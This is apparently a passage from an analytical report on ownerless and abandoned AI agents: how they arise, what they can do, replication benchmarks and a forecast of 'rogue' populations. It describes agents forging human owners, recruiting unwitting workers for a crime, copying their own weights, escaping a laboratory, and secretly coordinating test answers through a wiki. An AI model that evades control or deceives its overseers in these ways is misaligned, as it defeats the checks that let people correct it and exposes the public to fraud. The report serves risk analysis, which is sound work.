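Companies that can stop abandoned agents can also stop agents they dislike. Chan and colleagues (2024) foresee governments imposing rules on particular agents, and companies ranking users by risk and unfairly refusing some of them. OpenAI asks how to prevent people from abusing shutdown powers to police harmless uses. A lease limits this discretion somewhat because it ends when nobody answers, without the issuer having to judge what the agent is doing. But an issuer could still reject an answer from a customer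 it wanted to drop.

A careless issuer of agent IDs is also a problem. TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite evidence that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those it had not certified. A company that charges for agent IDs would be similarly tempted to approve everyone who pays. Competition between issuers would protect users from a hostile one, but it would also let careless operators choose the least demanding issuer.

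### Forged owners

A tie between an agent and its owner is only as reliable as the evidence that the owner is real. OpenAI expects people to try to fake agents' identities, as they already do with identity checks in finance. A person who wants to release an agent could register it under a false name or pay someone else to register it. Someone who lends out their ID risks their reputation if the agent misbehaves, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that no ID system can prevent lending entirely.

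In the last stage of Hu and Fangting's fictional contest between regulators and attackers, an agent forges its own owner. The regulators now require proof that every owner and heir is human. Without breaking the rules, the agent sets up an empty organisation as its official governing body, buys proofs of personhood on a grey market, and hires people through a job website to sit for the biometric checks. It also registers a new wallet of its own as the human heir. When the real owner dies, ownership passes to that wallet and the agent owns itself. The registry shows a verified owner and complete paperwork, but an official reports being unable to arrange a meeting with the owner.

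The people an agent hires may not know what they are taking part in. Hu and Fangting draw on Joshua Krook's legal analysis of an AI that plans a crime and divides it among workers who each see only a small part. The workers lack the knowledge that the law requires for guilt, and the AI cannot be guilty because it is not a person. An investigator who traced the agent's forged owner identity would find someone who had once been paid to scan their face.

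Regulators can always introduce a stricter check, but Hu and Fangting argue that no check would end the contest. Each new one brings back an institution, such as a notary or a court, that blockchains were meant to do without. It also makes a verified human identity more valuable, which increases the incentive to forge one. No agent is known to have done any of this, and the scenario assumes an agent that can plan a fraud over months and pay for it.

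Recurring checks would make the fraud more expensive than a single registration does. An agent with a cheap model and server might cost about $82 a year to run, and paying somebody $5 a week to answer its liveness checks would add $260. The only income reported for the agents in *OpenLife* was $5, so none of them could have paid for a forged owner for more than a week from its own earnings. An agent with a rich sponsor could easily afford one, and one hired person could answer for hundreds of agents unless the issuer limited the number.

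## How capable and how numerous the agents from each origin would be

An agent would need money to hire a false owner, and it would need a capable model to plan the fraud. How the agent lost its operator affects both. A neglected hobby agent may have its operator's bank card and one of the best models on sale. An agent that somebody released permanently is more likely to have a fixed sum of money and a model that was several months behind the best ones when the agent started.

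### How much a lag of a few months matters

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. If the best models' time horizon doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks of this length, as a fraction of the best:

2^(−L/D)

Epoch AI, AISI and others estimate that open models trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months, which is about the recent pace, a model four months behind could handle tasks half as long as the best model's, and one eight months behind could handle tasks a quarter as long. An agent fixed to a year-old model could handle tasks one-eighth as long. If the best model could do a job that takes a person 16 hours, that agent could do one that takes a person two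 hours.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every seven months, a four-month lag would reduce task length by only a third, and a one-year lag would reduce it by about 70%.

The arithmetic is only a guide, because the lag and the doubling time come from different measures. Time horizons come mostly from software tasks, while Epoch AI's lag comes from an index of many benchmarks and AISI's comes from hacking. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months is the closest match, since it is based on the length of tasks. Time horizons may not apply to some kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models' success rate on freelance jobs was no lower on jobs that take people longer. Models finished some work in minutes that takes a person hours, but failed at tasks that are quick for a professional, such as writing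 down music by ear.

An agent on an old model also doesn't get worse at its work. Ruth's agent could write to map sellers as well in its third year as in its first. The lag matters when the agent competes with a company or agent that has a newer model, such as a company defending its network or another agent bidding for the same job.

### The agents from each origin

Anyone who wants to release an agent that nobody can recall has good reason to use an open-weight model, so a deliberately released agent would probably start four to eight months behind the best closed models. A prankster might leave it a few dollars, while one of Dean Ball's wealthy acquaintances might leave it enough money to run for years.

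Agents designed to have no owner, such as the automatons, have so far mostly used closed models. A designer who wanted such an agent to last would choose an open model that several companies sell. Qu and colleagues note that some model sellers, such as OpenRouter, accept cryptocurrency.

A neglected agent may well be the most capable of the agents outside the laboratories, because hobbyists can pay for the newest closed model. It also starts with more access than most released agents would have, since many operators connect OpenClaw to their email, files and accounts. It keeps both the model and the access until its operator returns or the provider acts.

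An abandoned agent normally keeps the model it had when its operator disappeared. If that was the best model available, the agent's time horizon would be half that of the best model after four months and an eighth after a year. If the operator had instead set the agent to use whichever model its provider currently ranks first, it would improve with every new release, with nobody checking what it did. The same instructions could then do much more harm when a later model followed them. An instruction never to back down, like the one in MJ Rathbun's persona file, does limited harm when the agent can only write an angry blog post.

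Automatic upgrades can shorten an abandoned agent's life because the newest models often cost more. In its July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $150 per job for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for other models, because Fable 5 costs more for each piece of text. If an upgrade raised an agent's daily cost from $5 to $15, $600 of credit would last 40 days instead of 120.

Subagents usually run on their parent's account, often with the same model, so they are about as capable as the parent. Some newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, also start more subagents, so better models may make orphaned subagents more numerous as well as more capable.

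A model that escaped from a laboratory would initially be more capable than any model on sale. If it had the six-month lead that Dwarkesh Patel estimates, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every four months, it could handle tasks nearly three times as long as the best public models could. But it would have to find computers outside the company large enough to run it. If it could not improve, the best public models would catch up with it in about six months.

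| Origin | Likely model, and length of task compared with the best public model | Money and access at the start | How it could improve | How long it would last | Rough number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Open-weight; a quarter to a half | Whatever the person provides; its own accounts | Further training, or a newer open model | Until the money runs out, unless it earns or steals more | Under 20 for every 40,000 operators |
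| Ownerless design | Closed at first; open-weight if meant to last | Money from token buyers or its maker; its own wallet | Rewriting its code, or buying a better model | As long as buyers, its maker or customers pay | Thousands, by one maker's unverified claim |
| Neglect | Often the newest closed model; about the same | The operator's card, email and files | Updates, or a newer model the operator has set | Usually hours to weeks | About 770 at any moment for every 40,000 operators |
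| Abandonment | The last one configured; half after four months, an eighth after a year | Leftover credit or a working card; old credentials | Automatic switching to newer models | Weeks to years | 10 to 360 at any moment for every 40,000 operators, from deaths alone |
| Runaway spawning | Usually the parent's; the same as the parent | A share of the parent's account | Very little, since most do one task | Minutes to weeks | Dozens or more for each parent |
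| Escape from a laboratory | An unreleased model; up to three times as long | No money; perhaps stolen credentials and computing | Its own research, if it has enough computing | Unknown | No known case |

The numbers for release, neglect and abandonment depend on guesses about how people behave, so they are useful mainly for comparing the origins. The range for release includes only agents whose operators have given up control, so it excludes any agent that a criminal still directs.

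### Whether an agent can improve by itself

Qu and colleagues describe how an agent might adapt without its maker. It would track its profits, failures and bans, propose a change to its strategy or tools, and test the change before adopting it. If results got worse, it would restore the previous version.

This works only if the agent can tell good work from bad. The Center for AI Safety found that agents doing freelance work tended to overrate their results. They did better when a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. But AI reviewers also make mistakes. An automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate on the jobs at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%. For one job, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the actual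 model was crude.

An agent that relied on such a judge could spend months making its work look better without making it more useful. Customers would correct the error by refusing to pay, but only after the agent had paid for the work. An abandoned agent with no customers would not get that correction.

Changing to a better model would usually help an agent more than any of this. If it can move to each new open model, it stays roughly as far behind the best closed models as open models are. Otherwise, its time horizon relative to the best closed models halves every four months.

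### Evidence that agents can operate independently

METR (2024) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities an agent would need to get and manage resources, avoid shutdown, and cope with new problems. AISI's RepliBench tests many of these abilities one at a time. In its first results, models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks.

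The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models could complete hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by 2025. Several of the skills needed for replication were also improving, but AISI observed this only in controlled, simplified environments. Its testers used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where they could, whereas a real provider might notice an unusual customer or require a phone number.

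Passing every part of RepliBench would not prove that an agent could replicate. AISI argues only that a model unable to do the parts probably cannot do the whole. The report's latest RepliBench results are also from the third quarter of 2025, before any of the models people use in late 2026. Tokenfeed reports that in more recent tests by Palisade Research, agents' success rate at copying their own weights rose from 6% to 81% in a year.

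Copying is of little use to an agent that cannot pay for the copies. The best available measure of whether agents could earn a living is the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on 240 real jobs from the freelance website Upwork that took people an average of 29 hours each. An agent succeeds at a job if human judges find its work at least as good as what the freelancer delivered. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the jobs. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, reports that on 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

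These scores come close to the point where an agent's expected income covers its costs. The 240 jobs paid over $140,000 in total, an average of about $580 each, so an agent that succeeded 41.3% of the time would earn about $240 for each job it attempted. If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 spending limit per job as Fable 5, the agent would make a profit. But half the jobs paid $200 or less. An agent that attempted only those would earn at most about $83 a job, and would lose money if it spent close to the limit. The calculation assumes that the agent succeeds equally often at low-paying and high-paying jobs, which may be wrong.

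It also assumes that the agent gets the work. In the test, each agent received the client's instructions and files, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours. It did not have to find a client, negotiate a price, answer questions or collect the money, which are the parts that the agents in *OpenLife* struggled with. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) warn that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

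An agent running on an open model, which no provider could cut off, would also earn less than one running on Fable 5.2. On Raschka's index, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matches Claude Fable 5.1, which succeeded at 17.9% of the freelance jobs. If K3.1 Pro is as good as Fable 5.1 at freelance work, an agent running on it would complete fewer than half as many jobs as one running on Fable 5.2. It might still make a profit, because open models often cost much less to run.

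### Ånestrand's forecast for 2026

Alvin Ånestrand, who writes a blog on forecasting AI, published a detailed picture of such agents in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), before most of this evidence existed. It follows *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by the AI Futures Project, until mid-2026, then departs from it. Its "rogue AIs" are AI systems that copy themselves and run without human oversight.

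In his scenario, a company develops the first AI able to do this in early 2026, and the first wave begins about six months later, when a developer publishes the weights of a similar model. Some people run it with too few safeguards, and others release it on purpose, usually with cryptocurrency to get it started. About 100,000 agents are running by November 2026, about a million by early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. The full scenario includes an "Initiation Forecast" on other ways the wave might begin.

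Ånestrand divides the agents of November 2026 by what they are trying to do:

| Aim | Share | Number out of 100,000 | Why the share is that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | People give them money to start with, and they spend most of their income on more computing |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | Governments pay for them and can hide where they came from |
| Miscellaneous goals | 7% | 7,000 | People launch them with all sorts of instructions, such as helping others or spreading a message |
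| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Defenders concentrate on shutting them down |

Most agents that earn money send some of it to the people who launched them. Ånestrand still calls them rogue, because he assumes nobody can control them. In practice, the person who receives the money may also be able to stop the agent, as with the shared wallets that Qu and colleagues describe.

His explanation for the large share of money-earners suggests that agents without owners would spread fastest. Suppose one population of agents spends all its profits on new copies and doubles every 12 days. Another pays half its profits to an owner, so it doubles every 24 days. After 120 days the first population has grown 1,024-fold and the second 32-fold. Ownerless agents would therefore become dominant even if most people launched agents to make money for themselves, provided the agents were profitable and hosts did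 not remove them.

Ånestrand's agents improve little on their own. In 2026 they can only train their model further or improve the software around it, and they remain much weaker than the systems inside the leading companies. The population improves mainly when a better model becomes available. For example, a stolen model called Agent-2 leaks in early 2027 and soon replaces most of the older agents. In comments on his forecasts, Ånestrand also expected ungoverned agents to be a few months behind the best models because open models are, and that has held up well.

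### What had happened by December 2026

Several of the conditions Ånestrand described were met roughly on schedule. By August anyone could download Kimi K3, and people could already use Automaton to start agents meant to earn money and copy themselves.

No public evidence shows 100,000 self-copying agents, or even a hundred, running outside anyone's control. The largest claimed population of agents trying to earn their own running costs was Sigil Wen's thousands of automatons, which were using up credits he had paid for. Nobody has identified a government's agents running outside its control either. Without a population of ungoverned agents to study, nobody can check Ånestrand's percentages.

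Large groups of agents have turned up in places where nobody expected them. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to exchange answers to a timed test. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), people believe the agents were OpenAI's, and volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used. One message on the wiki named another page to try if the first vanished. Willison notes that the agents' activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut them down, and that there was a last burst of edits at the start of July.

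If that is right, these agents depended on one company's machines and stopped when the company acted, so they were not the self-supporting population Ånestrand had in mind. But the public learned about them more than two months after they had mostly stopped, so a small group of ungoverned agents could probably go unnoticed for as long. A population of 100,000 would be much harder to miss, because on Ånestrand's figures it would include 20,000 agents conducting cyberwarfare and 3,000 trying to cause destruction. Their victims and hosts would have seen the attacks even if they could not tell who was behind them.

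Rogue AI Agent Tracker made a similar mistake over a shorter period. In June, the anonymous site's best guess was that agents would become "self-sustaining" around 16 August. It scored each of ten abilities using the strongest news story about it, then extended the trend. The high scores came from different systems, such as the University of Toronto's worm for copying itself and the DN42 agent for obtaining computers. No single agent had all ten abilities, and the lowest score, four out of ten, was for earning enough to cover costs.

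Ånestrand's scenario may overestimate how fast the agents would multiply. To go from 100 agents at the start of July to 100,000 at the start of November, the population would have to double about every 12 days. Each agent would have to repeatedly find money and a new host while companies tried to remove it. In July, the best agent could complete only 15.8% of the jobs on the Remote Labor Index, and the best open models were probably worse.

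Basic running costs would not have been the main obstacle. An agent using a cheap model and a small server would cost about $82 a year, so 100,000 of them would cost around $8 million a year. A wealthy person could pay for thousands even if they earned nothing. However, these agents would run only now and then to do simple tasks, and their budget would not cover the model calls needed for a difficult freelance job.

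Better models need far more hardware. Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on 64 accelerators, so 100,000 agents with a separate copy each would need 6.4 million accelerators. Many agents can share one copy, but whoever runs that copy can then stop them all. Ånestrand similarly thought that agents based on Agent-2 could never number more than a few million, because the model was too large.

The lack of a wave of ungoverned agents in 2026 is weak evidence that none will come in 2027, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% between July and November. If open models take four to eight months to catch up on freelance work too, one would match that November score, set by Fable 5.2, between March and July 2027. People could then release an agent that did well on these jobs and that no model provider could withdraw. It would still need clients willing to hire it and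 a host willing to keep running it.
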